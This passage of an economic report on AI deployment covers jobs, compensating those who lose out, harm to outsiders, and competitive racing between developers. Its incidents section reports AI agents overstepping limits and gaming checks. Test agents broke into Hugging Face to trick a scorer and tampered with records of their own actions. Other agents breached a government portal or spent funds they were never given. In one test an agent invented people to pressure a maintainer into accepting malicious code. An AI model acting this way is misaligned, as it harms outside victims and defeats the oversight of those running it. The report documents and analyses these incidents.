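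The whole gap comes from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. As in the American data, firms mainly hired fewer people, and wages didn't change. At the firms that used AI, employment was about 25% below trend in AI-exposed occupations and 7% below trend in other occupations.

The newer data explain only part of the disagreement, since Bonin and colleagues already saw a gap after two years. The studies also define AI use differently and compare firms in different ways. Firms that adopted AI in 2023 may have been planning to hire fewer people anyway, so the 11% figure is not a reliable measure of AI's effect.

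Total Danish employment has hardly changed. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the bank, inferred that people these firms might have hired had found jobs elsewhere, according to Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026). If so, other firms are making up for much of the lost hiring, and the cost to society is much smaller than one would think from the 11% figure. That may not last if many more firms cut hiring at once.

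### Why much better machines could help workers

Optimists expect automation to raise the value of the work people still do. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) uses farming as its main example. In the eighteenth century, 80% to 90% of American workers farmed. Machines have since cut that to under 2%, yet real income per worker is about 25 times higher. Corn now costs around 10 cents a pound at the farm, while a pound of corn chips costs about $4. Most of the difference pays for transport, processing and retailing, which still need many people and are the same weak links that limit growth.

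The argument depends on AI being much cheaper than the people it replaces. If an AI costing $48,000 replaces a worker paid $50,000, customers save at most $2,000, and nearly all of the wage goes to whoever supplies the AI. If the AI costs $500, competition can lower customers' bills by almost $49,500. They can spend that money on restaurant meals, nursing or house repairs, which creates work for other people.

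Pausing at the wrong moment could therefore leave an economy stuck with AI that is just good enough to replace people. But workers also need time to move to other jobs. AI Frontiers describes the Captain Swing riots of 1830, when English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines that had taken their winter work. Areas with more alternative jobs had few riots or none. Faster progress would make goods cheaper sooner but give people less time to change occupation.

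Rising demand for human work doesn't help everyone. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages outside office work rise by a third while office wages fall by more than a tenth. If AI and robots eventually do every task, people will have none left to move to. AI Frontiers considers this far off, but accepts that the owners of the machines would then receive nearly all the income unless governments shared it out.

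### Paying the losers

If automation makes a country richer, its government can in principle tax the winners and pay the losers. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, restoring office workers' income would take a transfer of 9% of GDP, about a sixth of what owners of capital would receive.

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey ways to redistribute income in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They argue that once AI can do all essential work, most income will go to the owners of physical capital, especially computers and robots, so taxes on wages would raise little. They favour universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of the capital, or a universal basic income paid for by taxing capital.

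Without such policies, the gains would go to relatively few people. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for ownership of public company shares.

National borders make compensation harder because a country can lose wages to automation without gaining the profits that would fund the payments. If an American bank replaces call-centre workers in Manila, the savings appear in the United States, where the Philippine government can't tax them. American politicians would have little reason to send the money abroad. Growiec and colleagues allow for such cases by separating AI that a country's residents own from AI that foreigners own.

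Adequate payments would also be expensive. Beraja and Zorzi calculated that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 to the average worker whose job is automated to help as much as their tax on automation. For a million workers, that is $20 billion. They estimate the total would be orders of magnitude more than the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US programme for people who lose their jobs to imports. If the government won't spend that much, slowing automation may be the more realistic way to help.

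### What if nobody pays?

Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, which is common in economics, a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, even if they never do. The test is useful for measuring whether total gains exceed total losses. Its defenders argue that most people gain more than they lose over many changes, and that a country that blocked every change with uncompensated losers would still have most of its people working on farms.

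That defence is weak if the same people keep losing. A 24-year-old who can't get a first job may miss the experience she needs for the next one. A dollar also matters more to someone who has less. Suppose automation cuts an office worker's income from $50,000 to $30,000 and raises an investor's from $500,000 to $525,000. The investor could repay the whole loss and keep $5,000, so the change passes the test. But if nobody compensates the worker, she loses 40% of her income while the investor gains 5%.

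The fact that people who lose from automation could be compensated therefore justifies it only if they actually are. If they won't be, a government has to judge automation by its actual effects on people, giving proper weight to how badly some of them are hurt. The gains can still be large enough to justify it. A worker's loss counts in that judgement even if she has no right to her old job, just as the bakers' losses count even though nobody owes them customers.

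The same standard applies to slowing down. Beraja and Zorzi's tax leaves other workers and later generations slightly worse off, and nobody compensates them either. But their losses are small and widely shared, while losing a job can cost one family a large part of its income.

Promises to compensate people are more convincing when they are already law. A government could pass a law now creating wage insurance that starts automatically when employment in an occupation falls sharply, and fund it with taxes on capital. If it waits until the losses occur, the people who need the money may have less power to demand it.

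## What harm can fast deployment do to outsiders?

The damage from an AI agent that breaks into a clinic's computers rarely brings a matching gain to someone else, unlike a wage lost to automation. It is hard to say whether such harm to outsiders outweighs the gains from fast deployment, because people fear enormous damage from AI agents but the known damage so far is small.

### Why a developer may not count the harm

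A company has a good reason not to hurt its customers, since they can take their business elsewhere. If an AI system harms a clinic that was never the developer's customer, the clinic has no business to take away. It can go to the press or to court, but first it has to know whose AI did the damage.

An outsider harmed by an AI agent often won't know who or what caused the harm. The agent can act through other people's accounts, and the best record of what it did may be on the developer's computers. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which deals with AI that gives legal advice, describes the difficulty of proving cause and fault, together with the cost of a lawsuit, as a nearly insurmountable barrier for users who can't afford a lawyer. Outsiders have one advantage over those users, because they haven't agreed to terms of service that limit what the company owes them.

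Even if the clinic wins, the company can't lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it doesn't have enough assets to fully compensate its victims. The economist Steven Shavell showed that such a company will ignore any liability beyond its assets when deciding how careful to be.

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of an accident that would cost outsiders $100 billion. Spending $300 million on better security for its tests would cut that chance to 1%. On average, this would prevent 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion of harm, so the spending is well worth the money to society. But the developer can lose only $10 billion, so the spending would save it an average of 1% × $10 billion = $100 million. If the victims could prove who was responsible only half the time, the developer would save $50 million. A developer that cares only about its profits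 would therefore not spend the $300 million.

How much this matters depends on the size of the accident and of the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier AI companies could pay about $20 billion in damages, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 and could pay that much, but a start-up probably couldn't. Almost no company could pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that Amodei fears from a hijacked internet.

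Developers have other reasons to be careful. An accident can ruin a company's reputation, drive away staff and bring in regulators. In the worst disasters, its executives and their families would be among the victims. They may care about everyone else too, but self-interest alone would lead them to count only their own small share of the harm. So the argument implies that developers will take too little care, especially against the largest disasters, not that they will take none.

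### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards for the test. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

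METR and Redwood found that the agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. OpenAI had at first thought they wanted the answers to the test. The agents also tampered with records of their own actions.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, the digital keys that its services use. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered its public models or datasets, but it was still checking whether they had reached customers' data. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside specialists and advised its users to replace their access keys as a precaution. OpenAI (2026) added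 that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, and that it had seen no wider effect on those services.

Nobody has published a total cost, but Amodei calls the economic damage minimal. OpenAI bore some of the burden itself, because tightening its security slowed its research. Hugging Face had to pay to handle its own emergency, at least at first.

The case also shows how hard it can be to trace harm to its source. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know whose AI was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that the attackers were its own agents, and it said so publicly on 21 July, which a less honest company or a criminal might not have done.

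### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's other cases

In Australia, the victim took much longer to find out. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information, or deleted anything.

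Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next using emails the government released. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, but it didn't tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the message. OpenAI therefore caused most of the delay, though the government added to it.

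The portal's known losses were small, but the response, which included a taskforce and a rapid review by several agencies, took up a lot of officials' time. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman about the late disclosure.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes several. One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had denied it access. Another paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In both cases the agent's written reasoning included doubts about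 whether to go ahead.

The number 19 is hard to interpret. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and test runs, so serious misbehaviour could be extremely rare. But the list contains only the cases that OpenAI found, often months late, and chose to publish. Even if only one run in 100 million went badly wrong, ten billion runs would produce 100 incidents.

Some of this behaviour may come from how companies train agents. In the hospital case, the automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct even though the agent had got the data without permission. Yoshua Bengio thinks OpenAI's training may have rewarded cheating that the grader missed, which would make agents more likely to cheat again. If he is right, better graders would prevent some of the harm. OpenAI has since improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and testing.

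### The British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to add malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

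Nine runs in 43, or about one in five, would be a terrible rate in an ordinary product. AISI measured it after giving the agents open internet access and switching off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the problem by permitted means. AISI warned against assuming that models would behave this way elsewhere, and initially couldn't tell to what extent the agent had thought it was in a fictional exercise.

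*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* describes AISI's October replay of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks, which weakens the explanation that it was only treating the scenario as fiction. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much less they would attack outside a test.

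The Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach and the British incident involved models running without their usual safeguards inside a company or a testing institute, so delaying the sale of a model would not have prevented them. Slower development might have helped, because it would have given the testers more time to update their precautions. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

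### What the small incidents say about large ones

Nobody has shown that an AI agent acting on its own has caused a disaster. That counts against very high estimates of the danger, but it is weak evidence against moderate ones. If the chance of a disaster were 50% a year, the chance of three years without one would be about 13%. If it were 5% a year, the chance would be about 86%. The models in use during those years were also weaker than the ones companies are building now.

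**Large cyberattacks.** Amodei's forecast assumes agents with the same aims as the July agents but greater ability. The assumption about aims is well supported, since hundreds of agents did cooperate in an attack that nobody had requested. OpenAI also expects such incidents to become more common as models get better at hacking. The assumption about ability is a guess. The US government estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage, and Amodei predicts at least twenty times as much.

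Defenders will also have better AI. Hugging Face used language models to help detect the July attack and to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of the usual days. Large companies can do the same, but small clinics and town councils often can't keep their ordinary software up to date. So AI could make the best-protected organisations safer while making everyone else less safe.

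**Biological weapons.** Some fear that a model could give an untrained person the skills to make a dangerous virus. Releasing it could harm millions of people who had no connection with AI.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) tested part of this in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a core set of laboratory tasks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the set, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

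The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but only about nine people finished in total, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). We also learn little from the trial about trained biologists, who may be better able to use a model's advice.

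Models have improved a lot since then. In September 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower risk threshold, which covers known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that a stronger model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. These are a company's judgements about its own products and are partly precautionary, but they show that Anthropic no longer relies on its models being too weak to help.

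**Loss of control.** AI systems could pursue aims that people didn't choose and stop people from correcting them. The most extreme outcome would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face hid evidence, and the one in the British test lied to people who stood in its way. Researchers had long predicted such behaviour, but until recently had seen little of it outside artificial tests. The agents were only trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they wanted lasting power. People also stopped them with fairly ordinary security work. Still, an agent with a narrow aim can do great damage if it is capable enough and people are in its way.

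These incidents make a serious accident easier to imagine, but they don't show how likely one is. To estimate that, a forecaster has to add assumptions about how fast models will improve, whether their aims will improve too, and how well people will defend themselves.

### Climate damage

Climate change is a slower harm, and economists have more established ways of estimating it. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a widely used model of the economy and the climate. It compares a modest case, in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier computer technology did, with one in which AI starts a new industrial revolution.

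| | Modest case | Industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person in 2100 (1.8% without AI) | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Extra warming by 2100 | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's economic gains lost to climate costs, weak climate policy | about 20% | about 25% |
| The same share with the best carbon tax | 3.6% | 1.1% |

Under the weak policy, the average carbon price is $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises by 2.5% a year. Part of the extra pollution comes from data centres and the rest from a larger economy, which uses more energy of every kind.

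The gains exceed the climate costs in both cases, and a carbon tax removes most of those costs without slowing AI. Forecasts to 2100 are very uncertain, and these figures leave out every harm from AI except climate change. But if the figures are roughly right, climate damage is a strong reason to tax carbon and a fairly weak reason to slow AI development.

### What outsiders gain

Developers also don't capture most of the benefit they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that US innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001. Consumers got most of the rest, mainly through lower prices. If the same share applied to AI, $10 billion in profits from innovation would correspond to about $450 billion of value to society.

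This is the best argument that a company looking only at its own profits might develop AI too slowly. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making developers pay for disasters, but it accepts a version of this argument. It holds that the insurance developers would need should stay affordable because frontier AI might bring large benefits to outsiders.

But the gains in Nordhaus's estimate don't simply offset the harm to outsiders. Most of the 98% that innovators don't keep goes to people who buy the new products, and their gains don't compensate the outsiders who are harmed. The estimate is also an average over half a century of very different inventions, so AI companies may keep more or less than 2.2%.

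It is also a poor guide to the value of extra speed. Suppose a company releases a model three months before a rival releases one just as good, and the model is worth $4 billion a year to society. Releasing early adds $1 billion of value. If being first also wins the company customers who would otherwise have brought the rival $2 billion in profits over the following years, the company gains at least $2 billion from a head start that is worth $1 billion to society. Innovators can therefore keep a small share of a technology's total value and still have too strong an incentive to hurry.

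Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This forecast is as speculative as his forecast of a hijacked internet, so anyone who takes one seriously should consider the other. New drugs must also go through years of clinical trials, so AI may speed up discovery much more than it speeds up cures.

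AI has already helped researchers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, which scientists can look up for free. But AlphaFold is a specialised system, so a limit on general-purpose models would not necessarily have delayed it.

When an AI model finds a flaw in software and the maker repairs it, everyone who uses the software becomes safer, including people who have never paid for AI. After the July attack, OpenAI's models found several flaws in a product that other companies also use, and OpenAI reported them to the maker. The same skill helps attackers, so the benefit depends on whether the repair comes before an attack.

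Restrictions on models can also hinder defence. When Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. A rule that made every model refuse such work would have protected some outsiders but left Hugging Face worse off.

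The best figures for benefits to strangers come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. According to a November 2026 report in Fortune, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Many of the people who avoided injury were pedestrians, cyclists or people in other cars.

The analysis is Waymo's own, and its result depends on which drivers the cars are compared with. In the same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. Still, even a much smaller reduction in crashes than Waymo reports would be a real benefit. That benefit is a poor argument against limiting the pace of frontier AI development, however, because governments could restrict the most capable general-purpose models and still let driverless cars spread.

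### The net effect on outsiders

What matters for outsiders is the net effect of the extra speed, and whether there is a cheaper way to avoid the harm.

Suppose that releasing a model three months earlier brings outsiders $2 billion of benefits and $500 million of harm. They gain $1.5 billion overall, so the early release is better for them than a three-month delay. But if two weeks of extra safety work, costing $50 million, would prevent $400 million of the harm, a short delay would be better still for outsiders and the company together. Waiting two of the thirteen weeks would lose about $310 million of the benefits, so the safety work would cost about $360 million in total, less than the harm it prevents. If the same work took four weeks, the total would be about $665 million, and releasing the model immediately would be better.

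The real figures are much less certain, and a small chance of a disaster could outweigh everything else in the calculation. The people who benefit are often not the people who are harmed, so sparing a cyclist from being hit by a Waymo car doesn't compensate a clinic that gets hacked. Some precautions require so little sacrifice that they are worth taking under almost any estimate. AISI is now adding live monitoring to its cyber tests and restricting their internet access, and neither change requires anyone to give up a medical discovery or a safer car.

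## Will competition defeat voluntary restraint?

An AI company that spends three extra months on safety may lose customers to a rival, a risk that a government institute doesn't face when it makes its tests safer. Many people conclude that no company will hold back for long. Some think history shows that people always build a technology once it is useful enough. Others argue that a company that slows down alone loses business to those that don't.

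### The argument from history

Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue from history in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives largely fix the course of civilisation. In their view, the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about.

Barnett and colleagues begin with examples of simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

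Barnett and colleagues also point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, currency, tax officials and professional armies, much as the Spanish did. They infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, so every society ends up finding it.

They also expect bans to fail when a technology gives its users a large, quick advantage and has no good substitute. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, but its efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad.

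Barnett and colleagues discuss two apparent examples of successful restraint, nuclear power and human cloning. Regulation did hold back nuclear power in the United States, but coal and gas also make electricity. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else is as powerful and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They argue that human cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage, so one generation without it proves little.

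They argue that AI is the kind of technology that bans can't stop, because a machine could in principle do any task, and a country that refused AI would fall far behind. They also don't expect companies to settle for tools that merely help workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, whereas a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

Mechanize has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It makes simulated workplaces and training data for teaching AI agents to do people's jobs, according to the launch statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *You Better Mechanize*. That interest is a reason to look closely at the examples, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

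### What the examples show

The world could have had the telephone without Alexander Graham Bell, since Elisha Gray was ready to take his place. A frontier AI developer is harder to replace because building a model takes enormous data centres, and somebody has to decide to pay for them. The computing power for GPT-4 became available when it did partly because companies had spent years buying chips. If they had bought fewer, that computing power would have come later. Because only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models, an agreement among them would cover most frontier development.

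The Aztecs are a poor guide to the timing of technological development. In 1519 they had no iron tools or wheeled transport, which people in Europe and Asia had used for more than two thousand years. Societies can therefore go through similar stages at very different times, whereas the dispute about frontier AI is over months or years.

The record is mixed even for nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues chose as the hardest technology to control. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine are thought to have them today, although many more could have built them. Treaties, alliances and sanctions have evidently slowed the spread of these weapons.

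Encryption is a good comparison for a published model, which anyone can copy, but it is less apt for building a stronger model, because that requires a data centre, which people can't copy.

The rule about substitutes also suggests that pacing should be easier than a ban. A firm that can't buy next year's model can use this year's, which will do much of the same office work. But an older model may not be enough for a government defending its computers against a newer one, or for a developer that wants to lead the industry. Governments and developers would therefore push much harder to break a limit than ordinary customers would.

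### How much a leading company stands to gain

The economist Joshua Gans states the argument from incentives directly: "We are not slowing down AI development because its economic value is too high." He wrote this after a conference where some participants thought superintelligent AI might kill everyone. He uses the claim as a premise, without trying to prove it, to argue that such an AI would have little reason to fear people who found it so valuable.

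"Economic value" can mean value to society or value to the companies that decide how fast to develop AI. Only the value to the companies directly explains their choices, and they can gain a lot from moving faster even when the extra speed is worth little to anyone else.

The leading companies are already worth enormous sums to their owners. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026).

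In September, OpenAI was seeking private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By December it had reduced its target to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The developers' suppliers also profit from the race. The chip designer Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, Xinhua reported in November.

Most of Anthropic's valuation depends on future growth. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports that the company's revenue reached $11.5 billion in one quarter, or $46 billion a year at that rate. In November, investors valued the company at about 33 times that.

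If Anthropic slowed down alone and investors then expected it to end up with a fifth less business, its owners could lose about $300 billion. If every developer slowed equally, Anthropic's profits might arrive later, but its market share shouldn't fall, so its owners would probably lose much less. Owners therefore have a much stronger financial reason to oppose slowing down alone than to oppose slowing down together.

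### A race between two companies

Two hypothetical AI companies each choose whether to go fast or slow. If both choose the same pace, each earns $50 billion. If only one goes fast, it earns $90 billion and its rival earns $10 billion. Each company that goes fast also adds five percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost each company $100 billion and outsiders $2,000 billion.

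A fast company therefore reduces each company's expected earnings by $5 billion (5% of $100 billion) and costs outsiders an average of $100 billion. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

| | Company A | Company B | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| A fast, B slow | 85 | 5 | −100 | −10 |
| Both fast | 40 | 40 | −200 | −120 |

If B goes slow, A gets 85 by going fast and 50 by going slow. If B goes fast, A gets 40 by going fast and 5 by going slow. So A does better by going fast either way, and so does B, although both would prefer 50 each to 40 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

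The table leaves out any benefit customers get from faster progress. The race would be better for the world than restraint only if that benefit were worth more than $220 billion. The companies would race even if customers got no benefit, because each is trying to win the other's customers.

A company always gains $40 billion of business by going fast, so this pays unless the company's own expected loss from the added risk of catastrophe is greater than that. If going fast adds five percentage points of risk, a catastrophe would have to cost each company more than $800 billion to make slowing down worthwhile.

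If it cost each company $600 billion, both would go fast, and each would expect to lose $10 billion. Neither would slow down alone, because the one that did would expect to lose $20 billion.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same trap in a fuller model, in which companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide their resources between speed and safety. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Once the market is large enough, the companies keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

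This could explain why some chief executives warn about AI while spending billions to build it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone. But in the model, if one company can convincingly commit to more caution, its rivals slow down too. In the two-company example, the rival wouldn't slow down, because going fast gains a company $40 billion whatever the other does.

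### What makes a race more dangerous

An earlier model lets teams choose how much safety to give up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, suppose that each team has some level of skill and can improve its chance of winning by cutting corners. The winner's safety level, s, is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. If no team knows how skilled it or its rivals are, each chooses

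s = μ ÷ (e × n),

or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. Here n is the number of teams, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The teams' enmity, e, is 0 if they don't mind who wins and 1 if a rival's success seems as bad to them as a disaster.

In this model, μ is how much skill matters to winning, and e is the teams' enmity, or how much they mind losing to each other. When both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If enmity between two teams falls to 0.5 while μ stays at 1, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. No team cuts corners on safety if skill matters enough or the teams don't much mind losing.

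Teams can become less safe when they know more about each other. If two teams at full enmity know each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leading team cuts corners on safety to stay ahead when a rival is close behind.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more competitors make the race riskier, and they list mergers among the policies that could help in some circumstances. But one of them, Polborn (2025), found the opposite in an earlier model. In that model, the most reckless player determined how much risk everyone took, and adding players made them less reckless. Governments should therefore be cautious about merging AI companies to improve safety, especially since mergers can also raise prices.

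### When restraint can hold

Some races have a stable alternative in which every company holds back. The two-company example would have one if a catastrophe cost each company $1,000 billion and the first company to go fast created all five percentage points of risk, with the second adding none.

A company that goes fast alone now gets 90 − 50 = 40, less than the 50 it would get if both stayed slow. But if its rival goes fast, going fast too gives it 50 − 50 = 0, while staying slow gives it 10 − 50 = −40. Each company therefore does best by doing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only rabbits alone. Companies that trust each other to stay slow have no reason to go fast.

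The blog post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* calculates when a race to build superintelligence becomes a stag hunt. Suppose a mutual pause is worth nothing to either side, winning is worth W and a catastrophe costs D. Building alone is then worse than pausing if the chance of catastrophe is greater than

W ÷ (W + D).

The cutoff is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A reader replied that a leader who hoped the AI would save them from ageing might value winning very highly, which would raise the cutoff.

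*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything, and even the risk of human extinction doesn't stop the race because everyone bears that risk, whoever causes it. The two arguments differ mainly over how a rival would respond. A company that stops gives up the prize and still faces most of the danger if its rival carries on, but both avoid the danger if the rival stops too.

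By contrast, the paper finds that well-designed liability, which penalizes only the company taking the risk, can deter unsafe releases. In the original two-company example, a charge of more than $35 billion for going fast would make both companies slow down.

### Pacing over time

Real companies can watch each other and change speed over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two companies that decide how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at its own rate. If the better AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

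Suppose a year of development at full speed raises a company's own profits by 20% and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety advances half as fast as AI could. If the yearly risk is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety, the results are:

| Yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race |
| 5% to 10% | Either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects of the other |
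| Above 10% | Can keep pace with safety; racing regardless is no longer stable |

The 5% is the extra yearly profit growth each company gets when both race instead of keeping pace with safety. Each company's profits grow by 20% − 10% = 10% a year when both race, and by 5% when both keep pace with safety. The extra growth is worth having only if the yearly risk of losing everything is below 5%. If that risk is above 10%, a company in the lead gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

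Both cutoffs fall if safety research speeds up, because matching its pace then requires less of a slowdown. If safety advances at 80% of AI's full speed, the cutoffs are 2% and 4%. Safety research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain and each model less dangerous.

Private and public interests can also diverge widely in the model. A 3% yearly risk of catastrophe would terrify most people, but the companies in the table above still race at that risk because each counts only its own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies would find it easier to hold back if they cared about harm to others.

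Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company can build up a lead before its rival notices. By the paper's formula, if the yearly risk is 5.5% and companies discount future profits by 15% a year, pacing holds only if rivals notice a company's progress within about a year. If the yearly risk is 7%, pacing holds even when noticing takes more than four years. Developers usually keep new models to themselves for months, so in this example secrecy would matter mainly when the risk is close to the lower cutoff.

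This result favours Amodei's plan to let outside evaluators see what companies are building. The newer model is a better guide to pacing than Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which information increases danger. Their teams choose only once, whereas companies that develop AI over several years can respond to what a rival does next.

Visibility isn't enough without trust. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each company fears that its rival may never stop, whatever happens. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. When the danger is extreme, a little trust can be enough. In one example, where a race lasts an average of one year before disaster, a company gains by stopping first even if it sees only about a 5% chance that its rival will follow, provided the rival would find out quickly. But when companies can find out quickly, each is also tempted to wait for proof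 that the other has stopped, and the race continues if both wait.

### Where the AI industry might stand

In several models, companies race when the risk is low, hold back when it is high, and could do either in between. The cutoffs vary widely between models. In the simplest version of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), always cutting corners is the only stable choice if it carries less than a 51.5% risk of losing everything. Above 92%, always playing safe is the only stable choice. These cutoffs follow from the game's payoffs and are not estimates for real companies.

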